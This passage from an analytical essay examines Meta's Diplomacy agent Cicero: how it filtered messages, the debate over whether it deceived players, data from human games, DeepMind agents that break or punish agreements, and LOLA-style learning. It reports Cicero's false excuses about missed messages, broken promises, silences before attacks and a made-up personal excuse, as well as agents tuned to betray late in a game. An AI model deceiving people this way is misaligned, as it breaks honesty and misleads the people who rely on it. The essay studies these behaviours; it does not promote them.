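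If the value filter worked as the paper describes, it could not have rejected every message alone, because it left five of the eight candidates. Other filters had to reject the rest. Suppose three candidates reveal the attack on Munich, three promise peace, and two just say "Hi Germany!" The value filter removes the first three, and the consistency filter removes the promises. Another rule rejected any message under 20 characters if it was the first to that player in the turn, so the greetings are removed too and Cicero has nothing to send.

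Some of the silence may have been decided before Cicero wrote anything. A separate model, trained on human games, predicted whether a player would send another message. Its inputs included the conversation and the board but not Cicero's plan, so a planned attack could not have affected its prediction. But the researchers also added a rule that made Cicero write to a player whenever its initial plan had the two supporting each other or attacking a common enemy. A player Cicero planned to attack would usually not get such a message. In the first two years, another rule made Cicero try to write to every player at the start of each turn, so this kind of silence was more likely later in the game.

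Silence can preserve a false belief without being a lie. If France promises to stay out of Munich, then changes its plan and says nothing, the promise is still the last thing Germany heard. A player who knew how Cicero worked might have taken a sudden silence as a warning, but Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing a program. People with five minutes to negotiate with six others also often fail to reply.

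Cicero also benefited from that excuse. Zijlstra recalls that after a silence, especially towards a player it was still working with, Cicero would often begin the next turn by apologising for not having seen a message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. He presumes that it learned this from human games, where players often do the same. The apology worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not repeat it to the same player. The partner would often excuse the move as an honest mistake and carry on, leaving Cicero in a much better position than before.

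Both parts of an apology like this were usually false. Cicero reran its planner after each message it received, and in the cases Zijlstra describes, it had ignored the ally's proposal because another plan was worth more. Some apologies may have been true by chance, if the message arrived too late in the turn for a new plan. But none of Cicero's honesty checks applied to the claim. The intent contained orders, and the consistency filter tested only whether a message made Cicero's planned orders look less likely, so a false claim about the previous turn's messages could pass easily.

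### Why the developers chose honesty

Zijlstra gives a strategic reason for keeping Cicero's messages in line with its plans. A player has to lie sparingly because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later. This is the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it is consistent with Lerer's reason for abandoning deception.

Cicero's developers thought that lying usually did a player more harm than good because of the later loss of trust, and they built that judgment into the program rather than having Cicero learn it from its games. They knew Cicero could not tell when an exception was worth making, so they removed most of the choice. Goff's view that Cicero did better when it was honest, which he also gave to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, would support the decision, but the main text of the Cicero paper gives no scores for a version that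 was free to lie.

The restriction covered statements about Cicero's current orders, but not broken promises, silence or made-up excuses, which can also damage other players' trust. In Zijlstra's account, a second apology for a missed message worked less well than the first, and Cicero had no way to predict this.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write in the Cicero paper that they controlled its dialogue to make it "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with, but acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Mike Lewis, another developer, went further in a remark quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab", since its messages matched its current plans, but that those plans sometimes changed. Goff said in a Reddit question session, under the account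 name MetaAI_Official, that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read transcripts of Cicero's games and reached the opposite conclusion, calling it "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. This definition does not require the program to have its own beliefs or intentions. In their view, a commitment is honest only if a player makes it honestly and then keeps it. Lewis had already conceded that Cicero did not always keep its commitments, so he and the paper's authors disagree more sharply about whether Cicero made them honestly.

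Park and colleagues' main evidence comes from game 438141, which Cicero won as France with more than twice as many centres as the runner-up. Cicero first agreed with Germany on an attack on the North Sea, which was important to England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Finally, it told Germany that they were ready and that England thought it had Cicero's support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it planned the betrayal with Germany before it offered England any help.

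That order of events would be close to proof if a person had been playing, but it is weaker evidence about Cicero, which kept no plan between messages except what the conversation recorded. The planner may have briefly favoured defending England and then returned to the attack. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, since England was misled either way. The change is also not very likely, because the agreement with Germany was still in the conversation and would have kept biasing the anchor policy towards the attack.

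A false promise that got through seems more likely, and the training method had a weakness in such cases. The intent model read all of a sender's conversations when it inferred the sender's orders. If a human France had told Germany that it would attack England and then told England that it would help, the model could infer the attack from the first conversation. The training data would then pair a reassuring message to England with a plan to attack England, which the researchers were trying to avoid. Dropping the turns with the highest lie scores would not remove such messages from the dialogue model's training data, because it affected only the training of the intent model.

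A promise to help "if anybody invades" is also hard to check against orders. Cicero's planned orders might be the same whether or not it meant the promise, especially if Germany was to make the move into the North Sea. The consistency filter would then have had little to detect. The value filter could have favored the reassurance, because it would make England less likely to guard against the attack.

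The charge of premeditation is partly right. Within a single turn, Cicero rated messages by how much they would help the action it had already planned, and a false reassurance could score well because it helped, which is what Park and colleagues object to. But Cicero did not devise a false alliance several steps ahead and then carry it out. The transcripts can't show which orders it was planning when it wrote to England. To find out, someone would have to run the released program on that conversation many times and record the planned orders just before the promise. If those orders nearly always included a part in the attack, Cicero was not describing its plan honestly, and Lewis's explanation would fail for this message.

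In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of both players' units, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. This looks more like a changed plan than a lie. A new message or a better offer could have changed the planner's result, and the agreement may have matched Cicero's orders at the time. But Cicero did not tell England that the agreement no longer held, so it failed to correct a false belief even if it never lied.

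In another example, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take safe gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. Park and colleagues treat the reply as an explanation of the deception, but it may also have been a false excuse. The planner did predict Russia's moves, and a predicted attack could have made the stab more valuable. But the dialogue model received only the chosen orders, the board and the conversation, not the planner's predictions or reasons. It wrote what a person might say after a stab, and any match with the true reason would have been a coincidence. Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations for Cicero's actions among the things that its intents could not control.

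Cicero told its plainest falsehood after its servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues credit the example to Dinan, a co-author of the Cicero paper. The researchers knew that the dialogue model made up details about its personal life because human players often chatted about theirs. They had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this, including "timezone" and "internet", but this message got through. Goff's word "accident" fits here in that no part of Cicero calculated that a girlfriend would be useful. Park and colleagues point out that the lie may still have helped by making Cicero seem human. Players' false belief that Cicero was human was part of the experiment, since the researchers had deliberately not told them which games included a program.

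The writer Gwern, also quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that honesty belongs to a whole system and that honest parts can add up to deceptive behaviour. This objection would apply even if every message had matched Cicero's plan. Cicero might choose one sincere proposal over another because the chosen one tends to lead to a position where betrayal would benefit it. The design allows this, because Cicero chose its own orders, and those it suggested to others, by their estimated effect on its final score, and that estimate could include the gains from later betrayals. It could then make the suggestion sincerely and attack when the opening came, without ever stating a false plan. Cicero could have learned from self-play which moves set up a betrayal, but not which words, because the dialogue model played no part in self-play.

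Whether this counts as deception under Park and colleagues' definition depends on whether it was "systematic", and a handful of transcripts can't establish how often it happened. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later measured deception in Cicero's games with people. The transcripts do show that "never intentionally backstab" was a poor description for anyone who didn't know how narrowly the developers meant it. A player who hears that an ally is honest expects the ally to tell them when a promise has lapsed, but because of its design, this was one of the messages Cicero was least likely to send.

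Park and colleagues published their paper in *Patterns* in May 2024, and Meta replied briefly to the press coverage. According to *AI Systems Are Learning to Lie* (2024), the company told the New York Post that its researchers had trained the models "solely to play the game Diplomacy". The rules of Diplomacy allow lying, so this is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Cicero cheated, but it does not address the charge that Cicero was less honest than its developers had said.

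## How human players fared with Cicero as ally and opponent

The people who played Cicero in 2022 knew nothing about its design and could judge it only by its messages and moves. It outscored most of them, but this is weak evidence that they trusted it, since a player can do well in Diplomacy through good tactics alone.

### The 2022 league

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy from 19 August to 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so a game took less than two hours, and no game went beyond the game year 1908. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

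The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero gained lowered the average of the other six players. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that each player would get from an equal split.

By average score, Cicero came 10th of 83 players. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 19 players with at least five games, Cicero came second to a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. Within the league, it also won an eight-game tournament that ranked its 21 participants by their best three games.

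The human field was uneven. Of the 82 players, 37 played only one game and 14 scored no points. Cicero needed less skill to beat this field by a wide margin than it would have needed to beat a table of experts.

The 82 human players filled 240 seats, so each met Cicero about three times on average, and two met it 11 times. But hidden usernames kept reputations from carrying over between games, so the league tested trust only within a single game.

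The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but not that these games included a program. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they feared that players would treat a known program differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. In the league, nobody wrote during a game that they suspected a program. One player said in a chat after a game that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts, but the suspicion did not spread.

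### Support between players

Neighbours may support an attack by a player they don't trust because it also suits them, or they may be too busy elsewhere to stop it. Diplodocus averaged a score of 26% to 27% against people in its own tournament without sending any messages. The two events had different players and endings, so the comparison is rough, but Cicero's score alone is no evidence that its messages helped it much.

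Orders that one player gave to help another are better evidence. Bakhtin and colleagues counted these orders in the league games. They also worked out what Cicero would have ordered at the start of each turn, before anyone had written a message, and what Diplodocus-High would have ordered in the same positions. All figures are averages per game.

| Orders | Supports given to other players | Supports that changed the outcome | Coordinated support moves |
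|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's final orders | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cicero's plans before the turn's messages | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

The last column counts the times one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. It includes both the support a player gave and the support it received. Diplodocus-High would have offered the most support, but much of it would have gone to moves that nobody made.

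Conversation seems to have helped Cicero coordinate. Over 40 games, its final orders produced 104 coordinated support moves, while its plans before each turn's messages would have produced 83. But four fifths of the coordination was already there at the start of the turn, either because the position made the joint move obvious or because of messages from earlier turns.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Cicero submitted only its final orders. The researchers compared the alternative plans with orders that the other players had written after talking to Cicero. If Cicero had stayed silent, some of those players would have given different orders, and the match could have been better or worse.

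People still coordinated about a third more than Cicero did. With the same number of supports to give, they more often made sure that the support matched the other player's order. This is the clearest sign in the league data that Cicero was a less useful partner than a typical person, even though it scored about twice as much.

Even a perfect record of coordination would not fully measure trust, because two players can arrange a joint attack while each keeps a unit at home in case the other is lying. A player who really trusts a neighbour moves that unit away, which these counts don't capture. Cicero also took part in only one coordinated support move about every six turns, so most of what happened in its alliances must have taken other forms, such as not attacking each other.

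### The number of messages

The researchers could not play thousands of games against people, so they also tested versions of Cicero in simulation, with 280 games for each comparison. One version sent about four times as many messages as usual.

| The single player | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
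| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, sending more messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |

Against agents that imitated people, the extra messages raised the score by 18 points. Their content hardly mattered. The talkative version still scored 52.0% when the researchers also removed the intents and all the filters.

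Allies in human games write to each other a lot, and the imitation agents had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly moves. They therefore treated a large number of messages as if it were an alliance. The false thanks for a convoy exploited the same weakness. Cicero's planner guards against it, and the extra messages had almost no effect against six Ciceros.

In the league, Cicero used the faster setting that produced the extra messages. Perhaps people also liked a neighbour who always replied. But in the 17 league games the researchers checked, Cicero sent about as many messages as it received, so it did not overwhelm its opponents with messages.

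Human players who talk more also tend to be more successful. In the human games that Li and colleagues studied, players who wrote more used every negotiation tactic more often, and eventual winners used more tactics than losers with the same number of supply centres, whatever that number was. But players may talk more because they are doing well, rather than the reverse, and nobody has varied how much Cicero writes to real people while keeping its moves the same.

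### Games in which people knew about the program

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes 24 games that a separate group of researchers ran with the released version of Cicero. Each game had two to four human players, whom the researchers recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 for about three hours. Cicero filled the remaining seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and games typically ended after 14 movement turns. The players knew from the start that they would face a program, and they guessed who was human as they played.

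Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. It won from 20% of its seats, compared with 6% for people. Cicero was clearly better, although people in these games also had to deal with a majority of players who shared the same habits.

The gap between Cicero and human players varied by country. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. Some of the country averages come from very few games. For example, people played England only five times.

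The researchers concluded that players could reliably identify Cicero, based on an F-score that rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. This score combines the share of a player's Cicero guesses that were right with the share of Cicero's seats the player found, and perfect guessing scores 1. But Cicero held around two thirds of the other seats. If the score measures how well people picked out Cicero, a player who guessed that everyone else was Cicero would have scored about 0.8.

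### Promises, lies and persuasion

To compare messages with moves, the researchers trained a model to turn each message into a structured description of the actions it mentioned. They counted a commitment as broken when a player told somebody they would make a move, or agreed to a request for it, and then did not order it. This definition covers undisclosed changes of plan as well as lies, so it includes much of the conduct Park and colleagues had objected to.

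People also marked each message they sent as true or false and each message they received as believable or not. Cicero could not mark its own lies, so the last measure in this table covers only messages that people sent.

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Suggestions that changed the other player's move | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
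| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% | no data |
| Messages that the sender marked as lies | no data | 2.0% | 5.3% |

The paper gives the last row as 0.6% and 3.7% because it divides both counts by all the messages people sent. Dividing each count by the messages sent to that kind of recipient is fairer, since people wrote more than twice as often to Cicero as to each other. By that measure, people still lied to Cicero over two and a half times as often as they lied to each other.

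Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected each other. Their suspicions were poor evidence that it had lied. In a sample of about 1,900 messages that experts also labelled, people marked 289 as lies, and the experts agreed on only five.

Knowing that a program was playing most of the powers may have made people wary. Cicero's mistakes could also be hard to tell from deceit. In a test game that Bakhtin and colleagues report, Cicero, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move. Italy protested that the move had been Cicero's idea.

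The low rate of broken commitments is uncertain. When experts checked the detector on about 4,800 messages, it found 20 of 28 real cases but also raised 19 false alarms, so nearly half of what it flagged was wrong. It also looked only at specific moves. In one game, a human Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero's Turkey and then deceived it, but the detector missed this because Italy had not named a move. It would miss Cicero's silences before an attack for the same reason.

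Persuasion was easier to detect because people entered their planned orders before the talking began, and the researchers could read Cicero's from its internal plans. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move without having planned it. Cicero and people each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, but people were half as likely to follow Cicero's suggestions as each other's.

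This doesn't necessarily mean that Cicero argued badly. It considered asking players only for moves they were reasonably likely to make, and a player who had already planned a move could not count as persuaded. People may also have discounted advice from a player they suspected was a program. In another test game, Cicero did argue successfully. Playing France, it wanted Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. Cicero suggested Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called them impossible targets, but agreed after Cicero laid out the fleet moves that would lead to Rome. However, the developers chose this example because it was a success, and one of them was playing Turkey.

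In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the programs did. About half disagreed that they could make plans with the programs.

### Whether strategy did most of the work

The researchers concluded that Cicero won mainly through strategy and had not mastered communication. They based this partly on 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries, only three of which could send messages. In a third of the games those three wrote normally, in another third only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

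The kind of message made no significant difference. The best of the three kinds added 0.2 centres compared with random messages, a difference within the margin of error, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

This test shows how little Cicero gained from talking to copies of itself, a special case. Bakhtin and colleagues had already found that extra messages hardly affected Cicero, but in their simulations a Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored about 4 points less against six normal copies. Communication therefore had some value even there, and it could be more valuable with people. The group planned five to ten further games in which Cicero could write to people only about moves, which would have tested this more directly.

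Cicero won even though people distrusted it, lied to it and took its suggestions half as often as they took each other's, so its wins in those games can't have depended on being an especially trusted ally. Trust may have contributed more in the league, where people thought they were dealing with another person.

### Cicero as an adviser

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. Their program, Pholus, showed players the orders and messages that Cicero would have chosen in their place. They ran 12 games with 41 people, some of them complete beginners. Cicero filled the empty seats and won eight games. Assuming each person took one seat, Cicero would have won about six if every seat had an equal chance of winning.

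Experienced players accepted 6.4% of Cicero's suggested orders and 3.4% of its suggested messages. Beginners accepted 32.6% of the orders and 6.3% of the messages. Both groups made less use of the messages, but the figures overstate the difference because players often rewrote a suggested message before sending it. Players who saw only suggested messages did slightly worse than average, while those who saw both kinds of advice gained the most centres.

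The study also found that when a player wanted to work with a neighbour, Pholus sometimes recommended moves that the neighbour would find hostile. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice reflected Cicero's own estimate of the best move, which made it less useful to players willing to give something up for a partner.

In one game, Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested evasive replies, including "I thought you were lying". Italy's player ignored them, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and held the city. The suggested replies were aimed at managing Russia's anger when the player needed help from another power. This is a single case, but it fits the planner's design, which dealt with one conversation at a time.

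### A partner who does not take revenge

Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Andrew Goff, a former world champion, as saying that many human players soften or start "getting motivated by revenge", and that Cicero never does. Meta AI's page about the games also features Goff and Noam Brown discussing Cicero's "patience, focus and empathy". Keeping an even temper is different from passing up a gain to avoid a later loss, though, and both men helped build the program.

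Cicero fought back when that served it. In the test position described earlier, it attacked England as soon as England refused to make peace. But it was unwilling to harm itself just to hurt an enemy. A feud hurts both sides and few human pairs ever end one, so being able to make peace with a recent attacker can be an advantage.

The disadvantage is that a forgiving partner is safer to betray. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that after a betrayal both players defect for k rounds and then cooperate again. The betrayer gains T − R once and loses R − P in each of those rounds, so keeping faith is at least as good when

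T − R ≤ (R − P) · (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ)

With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the sum in brackets has to reach 1.

| Rounds of punishment | Lowest chance of another round (δ) that keeps a partner loyal |
|---|---|
| None | Impossible |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| For ever | 0.50 |

Punishing a betrayal for three rounds deters future ones almost as well as punishing it forever, so a player can forgive fairly soon without inviting more. Only a partner who forgives immediately or almost immediately gives the other player no reason to stay loyal.

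Cicero could forgive at little risk in the league because nobody knew it would. Suppose again that people retaliate 80% of the time and Cicero never does, this time in the late-game stab described earlier, where loyalty was worth 35.8%.

| What the stabber believes about the ally | Chance of retaliation | Value of the stab |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly a person | 80% | 30.1% |
| One chance in six of being Cicero | 67% | 33.7% |
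| Two chances in three of being Cicero | 27% | 44.5% |
| Certainly Cicero | 0% | 51.7% |

A league player who knew that one of the six others was a forgiving program, but not which one, would still have done better to stay loyal, because the rest were people who might retaliate. Cicero benefited from their vengefulness, as Brown argued about anonymous games in general. In the 24 later games, about two thirds of a person's opponents were Cicero, so that protection would have disappeared, and a player would not have needed to identify the program before betraying an ally.

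People lied more to Cicero in those games. The researchers attribute this to a belief that it "does not hold grudges", but their survey did not ask about grudges, and people may simply feel less guilty about lying to a machine. If people were exploiting Cicero's forgiveness, they should also have broken more commitments to it than to each other. They did not, although the detector could easily have missed betrayals of a whole alliance.

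Human partners also forgave Cicero, but apparently with a limit. The excuse about a missed message that Dharna and colleagues record worked less well when Cicero repeated it to the same person. Forgiving a first offence but not a second lets an alliance survive an honest mistake and still punishes repeated betrayal, but Cicero's planner had no such rule.

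## Agents that punish broken agreements

Cicero had no rule for dealing with a partner who broke an agreement. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, gave Diplomacy agents such rules and measured how each one changed the payoff from breaking an agreement. Their agents made formal agreements, not ones in ordinary language, and these covered only the next turn. An agent could therefore compare its partner's orders with the agreement and know for certain whether the partner had kept it.

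### Making a deal

The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, started with no-press agents from Anthony and colleagues, which had learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning. They froze the agents' policy and their value function, which here estimated each player's chance of winning, then added two ways to negotiate.

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, two players can agree only on peace, which takes effect if both propose it. Neither may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so.

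Under the Propose-Choose protocol, each player may offer every other player one deal, which fixes all the orders the two will give next turn. Each player then picks one of the deals it has made or received, and a deal takes effect only if both sides pick it. A player can therefore have only one partner per turn, and a player who receives a greedy offer will probably pick somebody else's.

To decide whether to propose peace to another player, an agent samples orders for all seven players as if there were no agreement and averages the value of the resulting positions to itself. It then repeats the calculation with the same samples, redrawing only the orders with which it or the other player would break the peace. It proposes peace if the second average is higher. Because most of the orders stay the same, the difference between the averages comes mainly from the peace rather than from luck in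 the sampling.

With fully specified deals, the agent also has to consider what the other player would accept. It scores each deal with a formula from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution:

score = (own value with the deal − own value without it) × (partner's value with the deal − partner's value without it)

The agent scores a deal between two players by multiplying their gains in percentage points. If each has a 14% chance of winning without a deal, a deal that raises their chances to 20% and 15% scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 17% scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the agent prefers the balanced deal. A player who turns down a deal may find another partner, so the agent also simulates bargaining among all seven players to estimate what each could get elsewhere.

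Kramár and colleagues first made the agreements binding. Agents that could make peace won up to 1.56 times as often as the same agents without negotiation, and agents that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game.

### Breaking a deal and responding to it

The researchers then let agents break their agreements. A "Simple Deviator" negotiates normally but chooses its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the deal. It breaks the deal if the best action that does so has even a slightly higher estimated value than the best action that keeps it.

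They also built two kinds of agents that respond when a partner breaks a deal with them. One kind, the shunners, refuses any further deals with the breaker for the rest of the game. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, call this a mild reaction. The other kind, the punishers, also tries to make the breaker lose. A punisher normally chooses the action with the highest value for itself, V(own), but after a breach it maximises

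V(own) − α · V(breaker)

The researchers set α to 1, so a punisher will give up one point of its own chance of winning if doing so lowers the chance of the agent that broke the agreement by more than one point. Only the betrayed agent punishes, and it always keeps its own agreements.

| Agents compared | How often the first kind won, relative to the second |
|---|---|
| Negotiators and silent agents, with binding deals | Up to 1.56 times (peace) or 2.49 times (exact orders) |
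| Conditional Deviators and agents that never respond | Two to three times |
| Conditional Deviators and shunners | Less often, or with a much smaller advantage |
| Conditional Deviators and a majority of punishers | Much less often |
| One tuned breaker and six punishers | 1.017 times (peace) or 1.010 times (exact orders) |

Simple Deviators also clearly beat agents that never respond to broken agreements, even though they ignore their partners' promises. Keeping an agreement that nobody enforces evidently put agents at a disadvantage.

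The Conditional Deviator did badly against punishers because its value function was trained on games without agreements. After a breach, it gave a position the same value whether or not the partner would retaliate for the rest of the game. Cicero's value function did not take promises into account either, but its anchor policy slightly favoured keeping them, while nothing in the Conditional Deviator discouraged breaking them.

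### How punishment changes the best choice

The ratios are easier to compare as chances of winning. If one player wins r times as often as each of the other six, its share of the wins is r ÷ (r + 6). The calculation below assumes that the two-to-three range applies to a single player who breaks agreements and that the shares add up to 100%.

| Policy of one player | Against six agents that never respond | Against six punishers |
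|---|---|---|
| Keep every deal | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Break a deal whenever it seems to pay | 25% to 33% | Below 14.3% |
| Break a deal only at well-chosen moments | Not tested | 14.5% |

Punishers behave like ordinary negotiators until someone betrays them, so an honest player has the same chance of winning against either. Constant betrayal roughly doubles that chance against agents that never respond, but it does worse than honesty against punishers. Even the best agreement-breaking agent the researchers found gained only about 0.2 percentage points against punishers.

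### Breakers that learned to wait

To find that breaker, Kramár and colleagues gave an agent two thresholds. It kept every deal until the immediate gain from a breach was above the first threshold and the partner's power to retaliate was below the second. From then on it behaved like a Conditional Deviator. They tested a grid of threshold pairs, playing more than 40,000 games with each, and kept the pair that won most often against six punishers.

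The estimate of a partner's power to retaliate is the smaller of the partner's own chance of winning and the combined chance of everyone except the partner and the breaker. If the breaker has a 60% chance of winning, the partner 10% and the others 30%, the estimate is 10%, because a weak partner can do little. If the breaker has 45%, the partner 50% and the others 5%, the estimate is only 5%. With nobody else in contention, the partner already has strong reason to attack the breaker, so a breach adds little to the threat.

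The tuned breaker kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its agreements on exact orders. On average, it broke peace agreements at turn 82, in games that averaged 101 turns, and agreements on exact orders at turn 93, in games that averaged 110. The thresholds don't depend on the turn, so it presumably broke deals late because that is when large gains and weak partners tend to coincide. Kramár and colleagues note that people also sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game, and suggest that the design of Diplomacy may favor this.

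The breaker won about 53% of the games in which it broke a deal, but it waited until it was already doing well, so it might have won many of them anyway. If it broke a deal in one game out of 20, it would have won about 49% of those same games by staying honest, since breaking deals raised its overall chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points.

Even that small advantage may be partly luck. If every game had one winner, the ratio of 1.017 would have a standard error of about 0.014 over 40,000 games, and picking the best result from a grid tends to exaggerate the advantage.

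This agent accounted for the later consequences of breaking a promise, though it never predicted how a partner would react. Its two thresholds were set over tens of thousands of games, at levels where betrayal was rarely worth it. Its underlying policy first learned from human games, but it was not restrained by a human habit of keeping promises.

### Who pays for punishment

An ordinary agent will already hurt a player who broke an agreement if doing so improves its own chance of winning. The punisher's extra term changes its choice only when the punisher estimates that punishing would lower that chance.

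Suppose a punisher can choose between two actions after a breach. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Punisher's chance of winning | Breaker's chance | The other five combined | Punisher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look after itself | 20% | 30% | 50% | −10 |
| Attack the breaker | 18% | 22% | 60% | −4 |

The punisher attacks, which costs it 2 points and costs the breaker 8. The five bystanders gain 10 points without doing anything.

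Punishing can still be worthwhile if it deters breaches. But a Conditional Deviator doesn't anticipate punishment, so within a single game the punisher only loses by punishing it. The tuned breaker did adjust to punishment, but only because it had played many games against punishers, so the benefit went to agents in later games. Once potential breakers have learned to keep agreements, punishers lose little because they seldom have to punish.

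Kramár and colleagues describe a population of punishers as close to an equilibrium but not in one. They found that punishers could have reasons to break deals themselves, or to stop punishing when it did too much damage to their own position. An agent that gave up punishing would avoid that damage and still benefit from the others' threats, and if enough agents did so, constant betrayal would become advantageous again. This could not happen in the experiments because the researchers had programmed the agents to punish and kept that behavior fixed. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents, or keeping a record of each player's conduct, might help to sustain cooperation.

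Broken promises made in ordinary language would also be harder to punish. The program that looked for broken commitments in Cicero's later games was wrong about nearly half of the messages it flagged. An agent that relied on such evidence to punish players for the rest of the game would ruin many sound alliances.

### Why simple learners defect

Kramár and colleagues built punishment into their agents. Researchers have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study whether agents can learn to punish on their own. In the version Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, each player got −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator −3. Each round counted for 96% as much as the one before, far above the 50% that cooperation needs with these payoffs, yet pairs of simple learners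 ended up defecting almost all the time.

A "naive" learner changes its policy in the direction that would most improve its score if its partner's policy stayed the same. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show why this tends to lead to bad outcomes. In their model, a player cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated in the last round and with probability q if the partner defected. The difference, r = p − q, measures how strongly the player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and 0 for a player who always cooperates or always defects.

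Let x be how often the learner cooperates, c the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to the partner. In the long run, a partner with strategy (p, q) cooperates with probability q + r·x, so the learner's average payoff per round is

b · (q + r·x) − c·x = b·q + (b·r − c) · x

A learner therefore gains from cooperating more often only if its partner's r is greater than c/b, which is one half with Foerster's payoffs. If the partner's p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds one half only one time in eight, so with most untrained partners a learner does better by cooperating less.

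The learner could change this by reciprocating more strongly. Once its own r is above one half, the partner starts to gain from cooperating and will learn to do so. But the learner benefits only after the partner's policy has changed, and a naive learner treats that policy as fixed.

### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

The method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, LOLA, includes the partner's next learning step in the calculation. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected scores. A naive learner tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA learner tries to increase

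V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the change a naive partner would make next, and η is the size of its learning step. Since V₂ depends on both policies, the first player can influence that change through θ₁. If the first player answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, cooperating becomes more profitable for the partner, so the partner's next learning step moves toward cooperation. LOLA thus rewards a player for giving its partner a reason to cooperate.

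| Pair of learners | First player's score per round | Second player's score per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

In 50 training runs with two LOLA learners, the players followed tit-for-tat 81% of the time, although nobody had programmed them to reciprocate and each was trained to raise only its own score. A naive learner also scored higher with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, though it scored lower than its LOLA partner.

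The basic LOLA method needs the partner's policy and payoffs, which a Diplomacy player would not have. The researchers also tested a version that estimates the policy from the partner's moves. In the test game, two players collect coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. LOLA learners with full access to the partner's policy took their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that estimated it took their own colour about 60% of the time. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

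An agent that influences how its partner learns can produce an unfair result. Dharna and colleagues describe a later method, M-FOS, whose agents discovered extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best option but gives the extorting agent the larger share of the gains.

### Reacting during a game and changing through training

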